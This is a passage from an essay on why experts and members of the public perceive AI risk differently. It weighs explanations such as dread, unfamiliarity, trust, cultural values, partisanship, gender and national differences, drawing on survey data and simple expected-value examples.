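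Worry may also depend only weakly on probability. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment, the amount people would pay to avoid an electric shock rose only slightly as the shock became more likely. If people react similarly to AI disasters, the difference between 35 and 62 percent would hardly affect how worried they feel.

People can think an event likely without being alarmed by it. A superforecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of an event that kills fifty people may accept it as a normal hazard of a useful technology, as most people accept plane crashes. People can also want action against a risk they consider unlikely. When the XPT's organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at less than half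 a percent, so the superforecasters can't have favoured AI because they thought extinction was likely.

### Why the surveys disagree

Nobody can yet say why voters gave higher probabilities than experts in the 2023 survey while the public gave lower ones in the 2026 survey, because the surveys differ in so many ways. The size of the event may explain part of the difference. The public may underestimate the chance of a moderate disaster and overestimate the chance of an extreme one, as people do with common and rare causes of death. This can't easily explain the full difference, because voters in 2023 gave higher probabilities across the 18 harms as a whole, and many of those harms were far from extreme.

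The choice of experts probably matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed only machine-learning researchers, while LEAP also includes economists and policy specialists, and many of the XPT's experts came from a movement that was already concerned about AI. However, Murphy and colleagues found little difference between LEAP's types of expert on questions about AI progress. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was also 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with the 2 percent that the XPT's graduates gave for extinction alone. So machine-learning researchers are not reliably less worried than the public, though the broader definition may explain that difference.

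Which members of the public took part may matter as much. Both teams recruited through CloudResearch Connect, so the website probably doesn't explain the difference. But LEAP's participants had already shown that they would work for weeks on difficult questions, and they spent roughly five minutes on each forecast rather than 15 seconds. They also receive rewards for accuracy on questions that researchers can check. This practice might make people more cautious about high estimates, or the people who enjoy it might have been more cautious to begin with.

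Finally, experts may have changed their minds between October 2023 and mid-2026, as AI systems became much more capable. Comparing the two surveys can't show whether they did, because the questions covered different events. In a direct test, one group of experts and one random sample of the public would estimate the probability of both the fifty-death event and extinction, with some of each group answering in percentages and others in odds. Everyone would also report how worried they were and what benefits they expected, so that researchers could see how closely people's worry followed their probability estimates.

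## Do dread and unfamiliarity explain alarm about AI?

The psychometric paradigm offers one explanation for why people might be alarmed by a disaster they consider unlikely. Some qualities of a hazard frighten people regardless of how likely it is, and AI seems to have several of them. It is new, its developers don't fully understand how it works, few people had any say in its release, and some experts think it could kill everyone.

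The evidence gives some support to the idea that dread explains alarm about AI, and very little to the idea that unfamiliarity does. The support for dread is mainly for the parts of it that concern control and fairness. If dread and unfamiliarity both explain alarm, people should rate AI high on both, and those ratings should predict how risky they think it is. Alarm should also fall as people get used to AI, and people should give extinction and other dreaded harms too much weight compared with ordinary ones such as lost jobs.

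### AI beside nuclear power and GM food

Nobody seems to have published ratings of today's AI for dread and unfamiliarity alongside ratings of nuclear power and gene technology. The nearest substitute is a survey for *Priorities for Preventive Action*, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks in the summer of 2017. Each participant compared 60 pairs of risks, choosing, for example, which worried them more or which was more unfair to its victims. In the table, 1 is the highest rank and 100 the lowest.

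| Quality | AI | Nanotechnology | Nuclear meltdowns | Nuclear war | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | 90 | 97 | 29 | 7 | 19 |
| Disaster potential | 97 | 98 | 40 | 5 | 28 |
| Unfairness to victims | 93 | 99 | 29 | 11 | 34 |
| Government's responsibility to protect people | 69 | 61 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Number of deaths | 96 | 92 | 94 | 98 | 90 |
| Priority for government action | 88 | 89 | 49 | 21 | 17 |

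AI worried people about as much as train or bicycle accidents did. Only nanotechnology, hernias and extraterrestrials ranked lower than AI for disaster potential. Participants thought AI and nuclear meltdowns both killed very few people, yet meltdowns ranked 61 places higher for worry. Each rank is based on roughly 400 comparisons, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

These results are strong evidence against unfamiliarity as an explanation for alarm. AI, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments were among the newest and most obscure items on the list, and all three were among the eleven that worried people least. Participants worried far more about cyberattacks, which AI can help carry out, so the name of the technology may have meant little to many of them.

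The survey is weaker evidence about dread. The list covered only threats to life, and AI had killed hardly anyone by 2017. Participants also ranked heart disease first for disaster potential, so they were not thinking only of sudden catastrophes. Their opinions of AI may have changed completely since then.

Friedman also worked out which qualities predicted the priority that people wanted the government to give each risk. With every rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the equation for the 100 risks was

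priority = −0.066 + 0.287 × harm + 0.479 × unfairness + 0.370 × responsibility

The predicted score for AI is 0.25, close to the actual score of 0.26. For nuclear meltdowns, the predicted score is 0.55 and the actual score is 0.53. Unfairness and government responsibility account for almost all of the difference between the two predictions, in roughly equal parts, while harm accounts for about 2 percent.

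Unfair exposure is part of dread, so the equation supports that part of the dread explanation. The evidence for the catastrophic part is mixed. When Friedman added disaster potential and worry to an equation for the 100 risks, neither had a statistically significant effect, but both did in a separate analysis of individual answers. If Americans have come to see AI as something companies impose on them, they could want much more government action than in 2017 without expecting AI to kill more people than they expected then.

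The 2019 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries, allows a rough comparison between AI and GM food. ISAAA's *Higher Income Nations See Harm in GM Food* (2020), from an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that 48 percent expected GM food mostly to harm people over the next 20 years. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020), from the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, analyses the answers to a similar question about AI. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, the share expecting mostly harm was 49 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, 47 percent in North America, 43 percent in Europe, 25 percent in Southeast Asia and 11 percent in East Asia.

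The worldwide figure for AI must have been well below the figure for GM food, since only the most worried region exceeded 48 percent. Shops had been selling GM food for more than twenty years by then, so the more familiar technology caused more alarm. Newness also doesn't easily explain the differences between regions. AI was about as new in China as in the United States, but only 9 percent of people in China expected it to do mostly harm.

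AI's reputation relative to other technologies may have worsened since then. Trust-IT Services' *The role of science communication in the EU* reports a Eurobarometer survey in which 55 percent of EU citizens were positive about AI, at the bottom end of the technologies listed, compared with 87 percent for renewable energy. Interviewers spoke to 34,207 people in September and October 2024, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. But the question was about each technology's overall effect, so a low score could mean that people expect few benefits from AI, as they seem to in other surveys, without dreading it.

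### Studies that measure dread and studies that assume it

Data for a better comparison may already exist. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI and nuclear energy. About 2,360 people rated the standard psychometric qualities, with about 47 people rating each risk, and another 1,506 rated how risky the items were. The qualities predicted 82 percent of the variance in average risk ratings for risks the researchers had left out when fitting the model.

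This is impressive support for the paradigm as an account of hazards in general, but it is weak evidence about AI, because a model can do well across a thousand risks and still be wrong about one of them. Hussain and colleagues also finished collecting their data on 10 October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. And the two classic dimensions did not separate cleanly, since ratings of how new a risk was, and of how well the people exposed to it knew it, were associated with the dread dimension at least as closely as with the second one. This makes it hard to tell from these data whether AI frightens people because it is dreadful or because it is strange.

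Recent papers on AI often invoke the paradigm without measuring its dimensions. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as high in novelty and low in controllability, but their data contain no ratings of either. An earlier paper on the German survey of 71 scenarios, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), is presented as an application of Slovic's model. Participants rated how risky each scenario seemed, but the ratings don't show which qualities made it seem risky. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* uses the importance of a task's consequences as a proxy for dread, which leaves out horror and lack of control.

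Other researchers have measured something close to dread, but only for AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) separates the judgment that AI is threatening from the emotion of fear. It argues that people must see a threat before they feel afraid, but can see one without feeling afraid. Respondents who saw more threat did tend to feel more fear. In *Public Risk Perception of Generative Artificial Intelligence Based on the MIMIC Model*, Chen, Zhuang and Qian used factor analysis on Chinese respondents' opinions of 12 risks. Risks to people's own rights and interests and risks to society as a whole contributed most to perceived risk. These results help show which harms people have in mind, but neither study compared AI with other hazards, so they can't show whether people dread AI unusually strongly.

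### Has familiarity made people less worried?

In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, giving more people a chance to get used to AI. Overall concern about AI barely changed over those two years, and among adults under 30, who use chatbots most, concern rose by 16 points.

The overall trend is a weaker test than it seems. Suppose that starting to use a chatbot makes a person 20 percentage points less likely to be concerned. With 16 percent of adults as new users, total concern would fall by only

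0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points

and a few months of bad news could hide a fall of that size. The rise among young adults is harder to explain away, because it would have had to overcome whatever calming effect their experience had. Young people may have had particular reasons for concern, such as the market for entry-level jobs, but in that case familiarity offered little protection against those reasons.

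News coverage could have hidden a calming effect. Brauner and colleagues describe a study in which Sanguinetti and Palomo analysed headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Newspapers wrote more about AI afterwards, and the tone became more negative. The launch therefore let millions of people try AI but also exposed them to many more warnings about it.

Studies of individuals give mixed results. In *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, Krieger, Bouder and Wibral reviewed 64 studies and identified familiarity, trust and privacy as key influences on how risky people think AI is. Familiarity tended to reduce perceived risk. But the review covered AI built for specific tasks, mostly in health care, finance and consumer products. Years of experience with a banking app provide good evidence about that app but almost none about superintelligence.

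It is also unclear whether familiarity reduces fear or fearful people avoid AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, mentions a 2018 British survey in which 29 percent said they would avoid AI because it might replace their job. If worried people avoid AI, users will seem less worried than non-users even if using AI does not reduce worry.

Knowledge seems to affect perceived benefits more reliably than perceived risks. For *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) surveyed 291 people, most of them young Europeans. Those who thought they knew more about AI considered it somewhat more valuable to society (r = 0.23), but self-rated knowledge was not significantly related to perceived risk. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Lee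 and colleagues that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it were more inclined to recognise its benefits.

These results make sense if knowing about AI includes knowing about its faults. They also match the 2013 replication of the original psychometric study, in which perceived risk was higher for hazards that the people exposed to them knew well. But Gabbiadini and colleagues only asked people how much they thought they knew, and such self-ratings can be unreliable, as they were among the most extreme opponents of GM food.

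For their main study, Gabbiadini and colleagues chose applications that at least two-thirds of people in an earlier test knew of and knew used AI. Participants saw medical applications such as assisted surgery as the riskiest. Obscurity can't be the reason, since all the applications were well known. A more likely reason is that a mistake during surgery can kill the patient, although few participants can have had much personal experience of AI in an operating theatre.

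### Chatbots, superintelligence and science fiction

Defenders of the unfamiliarity explanation can reply that using a chatbot doesn't make advanced AI familiar. Getting help with emails doesn't teach people how an AI system would behave if it ran a power grid or no longer needed human instructions. On this view, concern has stayed high because the systems that worry people most are as unfamiliar as ever.

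That is a reasonable point about extinction and loss of control. It is less convincing for lost jobs, false information and invasions of privacy, which worry more people and which they associate with AI they can already use. It also makes the explanation very hard to refute, because nobody can become familiar with a system that doesn't exist yet, so continued alarm would always fit. Familiarity may not end alarm anyway, since Americans still considered nuclear power very risky in 2013, when it no longer seemed especially unfamiliar.

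Thinking machines are also an old idea. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity, and many films have repeated the story. Brauner and colleagues describe a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in which a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. The World Risk Poll defined AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", which probably reminded respondents of such stories.

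Fiction may have made AI both more familiar and more frightening. It gives people a vivid picture of disaster, which can make disaster seem more likely through the availability heuristic. But people can't learn from a film how a real AI system works or how likely it is to fail. AI is an old idea, but AI products are new and scientists still understand AI poorly. A single score for unfamiliarity would hide these differences.

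### The failures people miss

According to the psychometric paradigm, hazards that people can't observe, such as radiation, should be especially alarming. With AI, though, people seem to overlook much of what they can't see. Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios to represent 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists in responsible AI checked which failure each one illustrated.

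Participants readily recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as *hallucination* (invented information presented as fact). But they were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when developers collect data improperly or make poor decisions about a system's design and release. Many people can therefore use a chatbot competently without knowing how its developers' choices might harm them or others.

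Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a problem, not how much it alarmed them. But people can hardly worry about a problem they don't know exists. Radiation is invisible, but people have heard that it causes cancer. Few have heard an equally simple account of what can go wrong when a company collects training data. On the psychometric scales, a hazard is unfamiliar if people say its risks are poorly known, and they can say that only about a hazard they have already noticed. Some of the least familiar risks of AI may therefore cause too little alarm.

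### Which harms should dread predict?

More Americans worry about AI's effects on jobs and privacy than about extinction, and more fear people misusing AI than AI acting by itself. Dread alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it would lead people to worry most about the most horrifying outcome. Even when asked about grave threats, people rarely think of AI first. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a 2023 poll in which about 17 percent of people chose AI or robots from a list of possible threats, while 38 percent chose climate change and 55 percent chose nuclear war. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list, about 7 percent of Americans mentioned AI.

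To test whether people overweight dreaded harms, researchers would need each person's worry, probability estimate and judgment of severity for the same harms. A ranking of worries isn't enough, because people also think some harms much likelier than others. Suppose a person gives mass unemployment a 70 percent chance and extinction a 2 percent chance. If their worry followed probability alone, they would worry 35 times as much about unemployment. If they worry only twice as much about it, then relative to unemployment they worry more than 17 times as much about extinction as its probability would justify. But extinction would also be far worse than unemployment, so the same person may be worrying about it too little by the standard of expected harm.

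Lack of control and involuntary exposure fit public worries much better than horror does. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's respondents felt powerless over the development of AI, which they thought governments and companies controlled. In a 2020 survey described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, people were uncomfortable with devices that seemed autonomous or intrusive, such as smart locks and systems that detect emotions. Smart locks are unlikely to inspire horror, but they can shut their owners out. Workers who lose their jobs to AI and people whose faces appear in fake videos did not choose to take those risks.

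People seem to object particularly strongly to harm that someone inflicts on purpose. Friedman's participants ranked terrorism only 51st of 100 for deaths, but second for unfairness and third for government priority. If people react to AI misuse in the same way, that could help explain why they worry more about a criminal with an AI model than about a rogue AI system.

Control and consent, however, may not be part of dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied factor analysis to American opinions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatality and felt dread grouped together in all four cases, but in two of them lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third dimension. If AI is similar, people may resent having no say over it without feeling the dread that nuclear accidents inspire, and a campaign to calm their fears would not address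 that resentment.

Fear of AI also doesn't always make people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries and predicted that those who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to support its military use, but found the opposite. Respondents may have thought their country shouldn't leave a dangerous technology to its enemies. Some may also have rated AI as high-risk simply because they thought it was important. Either explanation casts doubt on using risk ratings to measure dread.

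### People who worry about AI also worry about driving

Dread and unfamiliarity are least useful for explaining differences between people. Rafe and colleagues studied these differences directly, using 5,255 Americans' answers to nine questions about the risks of AI in a Pew survey. They applied latent class analysis, which groups people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. The best solution had four groups, which they named as follows.

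| Group | Share of adults, percent |
|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8 |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5 |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6 |

The groups more concerned about AI also considered speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads more serious. Americans have lived with cars for over a century, and most drivers feel in control, so neither the unfamiliarity of AI nor the special dread it may cause can explain this pattern. Some people may tend to see more danger in general.

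Others may simply prefer strong answers. Someone who tends to choose "major problem" in a survey will seem alarmed about both AI and traffic, even if neither worries them much. Rafe and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that people's worldviews shape their response to many risks. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the group called "Extreme Alarm" may partly consist of people who tend to give extreme answers. Any such general tendency would still help explain why the dimensions predict individuals' worries so poorly. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* criticises the whole paradigm for this weakness.

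### When dread is reasonable

Psychologists often discuss dread as a source of error, but giving extra weight to an irreversible disaster can be perfectly rational. Suppose a new AI system has a 95 percent chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 10, and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs 100. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

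so release looks worthwhile. Now suppose that a year of testing would cost 1 and reveal for certain whether the system was safe. Testing first has an expected value of

0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

If the company could instead withdraw a dangerous system after it had done damage of only 5, immediate release would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5, or 9.25, and testing would not be worthwhile. The chance of failure is 5 percent in both cases, but caution is worthwhile in the first because nobody can undo the larger disaster. These numbers are invented, and real tests are never so conclusive, but the argument doesn't depend on fear or a mistake about probability.

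Poor scientific understanding can also justify more concern than the official estimate suggests. Imagine that engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the engineers' figure. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear officials who thought major accidents essentially impossible had left out this kind of doubt. It applies to pessimists too. A person who is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity should lower their estimate to allow for errors in their own reasoning.

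Dread becomes a bias when it stops responding to evidence or spreads to things that don't deserve it. A person who would be equally frightened by a 1 percent chance and a 0.001 percent chance of the same disaster is neglecting probability, whichever figure is right. The German public's ratings suggest that dread has spread somewhat, since people considered it risky even for AI to help them have better relationships. An objection to unfair or involuntary exposure, however, is a judgment about who should bear a risk, and better estimates of the death toll wouldn't show it to be mistaken.

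Experts may feel dread as well. The fifteen risk professionals of 1979 showed no sign of it, but they were one small panel judging mostly familiar hazards. Nobody seems to have asked AI experts to rate AI on the psychometric scales. There are hints that many AI experts also consider more than expected deaths. The risk specialists surveyed in late 2025 used a definition of catastrophe that included the collapse of democratic norms, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains, and such a collapse might kill nobody.

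The academics in the German study thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity within ten years, yet they rated this as a greater personal risk than self-driving cars, which they expected to arrive. The higher rating could reflect dread or a sensible allowance for the size of the disaster, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Training probably makes experts better at noticing when a vivid image is influencing their estimates. But people who have spent years imagining how AI might go wrong have more of these images than anyone else.

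## Do trust, values and politics explain the differences?

Dread and unfamiliarity do little to explain why some people worry more about AI than others, so other researchers have studied whom people trust, what kind of society they want and how much power they have in it. All three factors help explain who worries about AI, but they account for little of the gap between experts and the public.

### Trust in the people who run a technology

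Few people can check for themselves whether a reactor or an AI system is safe, but most have an opinion of the people in charge. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked students about 25 hazards. When the students knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the responsible authorities saw lower risks and greater benefits. When they knew a hazard well, trust made no significant difference. Siegrist and colleagues also argued that people tend to trust those who seem to share their values.

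Americans are wary of the people who build AI. Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked a national panel to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 statements (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025). Some of the average scores are below, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favourable.

| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
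|---|---|---|---|
| They are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| They are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| They share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Their work avoids unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Their work benefits people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists had the worst overall rating of the three groups. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to unintended consequences, on which AI scientists had their lowest score in both 2024 and 2025. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by only 0.26 on competence. People seem to doubt AI scientists' intentions more than their skill, as expected from Siegrist's account. Some respondents may also have been thinking of technology companies, which employ many AI scientists and few climate scientists.

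People who distrust AI companies tend to think AI is riskier. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. Perceived risk correlated at −0.39 with trust in AI companies and −0.43 with trust in AI products such as chatbots. Each kind of trust therefore accounts statistically for between 15 and 19 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

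Bullock and colleagues then tried to predict who wanted to slow AI development or ban the most advanced systems. Age, gender, race, income, education, politics and exposure to AI explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variance. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent. Once perceived risk was in the model, the effect of trust in AI products fell by at least half. We would expect this if distrust makes AI seem riskier and perceived risk makes people want restrictions.

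Among people with the same level of trust in AI companies and products, those with more faith in the government's ability to regulate AI wanted more restrictions, presumably because they expected the restrictions to work. But people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and that trust went with wanting fewer restrictions. The two effects cancelled out, so faith in government had almost no overall correlation with support for restrictions.

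Trust may also result from what people think of a technology. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, a study of British attitudes to GM food, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) concluded that people's trust in regulators mostly expressed whether they already found GM food acceptable. AI surveys have the same problem, especially when the question is whether people trust chatbots, which is close to asking whether they like them.

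### Values and cultural cognition

*Cultural theory* holds that people fear the dangers that threaten the kind of society they prefer. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set it out in *Risk and Culture* (1982). According to the theory, someone who wants a more equal society will readily believe that a large company is poisoning a river, because this supports their case against large companies, while someone who values free enterprise will be slower to believe it. A person's worries about different hazards should therefore go together, which is why Rafe and colleagues use the theory to explain why people who worry about AI also worry about traffic. Their data covered political ideology and party, which are only rough substitutes for the worldviews in the theory.

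Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, made the theory easier to test. *Cultural cognition* is the tendency to judge evidence about a risk by whether it fits the values of one's own group. Kahan places people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,540 Americans. The people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the disagreement. Among hierarchical individualists, those with higher scores worried less about climate change, while among egalitarian communitarians they worried slightly more.

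Kahan and colleagues' earlier experiment on nanotechnology may be a better guide to AI because most participants knew little about the subject. Participants who received no information gave similar answers whatever their worldview, but those who read a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits disagreed along cultural lines. If AI is similar, teaching people more about it could increase disagreement.

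Critics doubt that worldviews matter this much. In Sjöberg's studies, worldviews explained only about 5 to 10 percent of the differences in perceived risk between people. Well-informed people may also reach opposite conclusions without distorting any evidence, because they are more likely than others to know what the scientists and politicians they trust have said.

Values seem to influence opinions about AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* (2023). Individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology all helped predict respondents' opinions of AI.

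However, the politics of AI has changed faster than worldviews usually do. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI, though the effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.22 and 0.14). By 2026, Democrats were the more worried party on several measures. Defenders of cultural theory could reply that people's values stayed the same while AI went from threatening familiar ways of doing things to giving power to large companies that egalitarians already distrusted. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain either result after the fact is not much use for predicting which side will worry more.

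### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats from 2021 until the two parties drew level in 2025. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025.

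Ideology explained only 2 percent of the variance in how people rated AI scientists in 2025, according to Walter and colleagues, compared with 17 percent for scientists in general that year and 31 percent for climate scientists in 2023. Liberals rated all three groups higher than conservatives did.

Evidence from the following year is more mixed. The table shows results by party, in percent, from Eom, Mackey and colleagues' *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

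| Survey | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 50 | 47 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 65 | – | 53 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI will affect the country negatively over 10 years | 41 | 46 | 36 |
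| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 61 | 58 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 45 | 29 |

The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the September poll is much larger than the gap of less than 2 points in October 2025. Part of the difference could come from the questions. YouGov's figures include only people who chose the strongest answer, and Democrats may express their worries more strongly. But in the Annenberg survey that summer, 22 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans expected AI's impact to be "very negative", so the two parties gave strong answers at similar rates then.

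The parties disagreed far more about regulation than about AI itself. In the Annenberg survey, the 5-point gap on AI's impact could easily be due to chance, while the gap on whether the government had done too little was 22 points. By late September, the question of how serious AI's risks were may have become political too. AI executives had just called for a slowdown and President Trump had rejected it, so for some Republicans, calling the risks "very serious" may have felt like siding against the president. China may also have mattered, since Trump's voters in that month's Politico poll were especially keen to keep America's lead over other countries, as Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

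However, Americans have not divided over AI as they have over climate change. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that concern about the speed of AI development crosses party lines and that few people think either party handles AI better. Polls that make voters choose between the parties have produced conflicting results. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. The results would probably have been more consistent if voters agreed about which party "owned" the issue.

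Party has a clearer effect on trust. Pew Research Center found that between August 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, which is a far more likely explanation than a change in what people knew about AI regulation. In 2024, 59 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in AI companies, but by 2026 that share had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. If distrust makes AI seem riskier, worry about AI could also come to differ by party.

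Some party gaps come from differences in education or work. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. Differences in education or work may also explain some party gaps in worry. But the make-up of each party changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why concern fell by 9 points among Republicans in two years while it rose among Democrats.

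### Gender, race and employer

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz surveyed 1,512 Americans about a range of hazards. White men consistently saw less risk than white women, non-white men and non-white women, whose ratings were similar. Most of this *white male effect* came from about 30 percent of the white men, who gave very low ratings. These men were better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents, and trusted institutions more.

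Biological differences between men and women cannot easily explain the effect, because non-white men rated risks about as highly as women did. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less danger in technology because they do more to create and manage it, and benefit more from it. The results could also be an example of cultural cognition. Kahan and colleagues later traced the effect mainly to white men with hierarchical and individualist values.

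Knowledge of AI does not seem to remove the gender gap, which also appears among AI experts. In the American survey by McClain and colleagues, 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The gap was smaller among the public, at 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to feel more excited than concerned (53 versus 30 percent) and to expect AI to benefit them personally (81 versus 64 percent).

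The gap in percentage points is wider among experts partly because experts of both sexes are more positive. In both groups, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to give a positive answer, and the same ratio produces a larger gap when the percentages are higher. The odds of a positive answer, meaning positive answers divided by all others, were 3.0 times as high for men as for women among experts and 2.1 times as high among the public. By either measure, the gender gap is no smaller among experts than among the public.

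McClain and colleagues could not test the racial part of the white male effect because too few Black and Hispanic experts participated. But 75 percent of the experts thought AI designers take men's views into account at least somewhat well, while only 44 percent thought so of women's views. This fits the suggestion that people worry less about a technology when people like them have influence over it.

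Women may also be less willing to gamble on an uncertain technology. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. Asked whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, women gave an average score of 4.87 out of 10 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. The researchers also used hypothetical lotteries to see who preferred a safe option. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that men and women who were willing to gamble saw similar risks in AI, while a clear gender gap appeared only among cautious people. Women were more sceptical of AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain, according to Northeastern University (2026).

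Whether women or men worry more about AI depends on the specific fear. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people, women were more afraid that machines would rebel, while men were more anxious about interacting with AI and losing jobs to it. The differences were small, at most about a fifth of a point on the scale.

Experts' trust in AI companies varies with where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60 percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Among the public, the figure was 59 percent, almost the same as among university experts. The two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, so academics are not simply more distrustful in general. Industry experts may know more about their employers' precautions, or may be reluctant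 to think badly of them. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to work for one.

### Germany and China

Differences between countries can be larger than any of these. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave 52 people in Germany and 60 in China the 71 scenarios from the German study of experts and the public. The average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100, were as follows.

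| Rating | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Risk | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Benefit | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Overall value | −11.9 | 19.7 |

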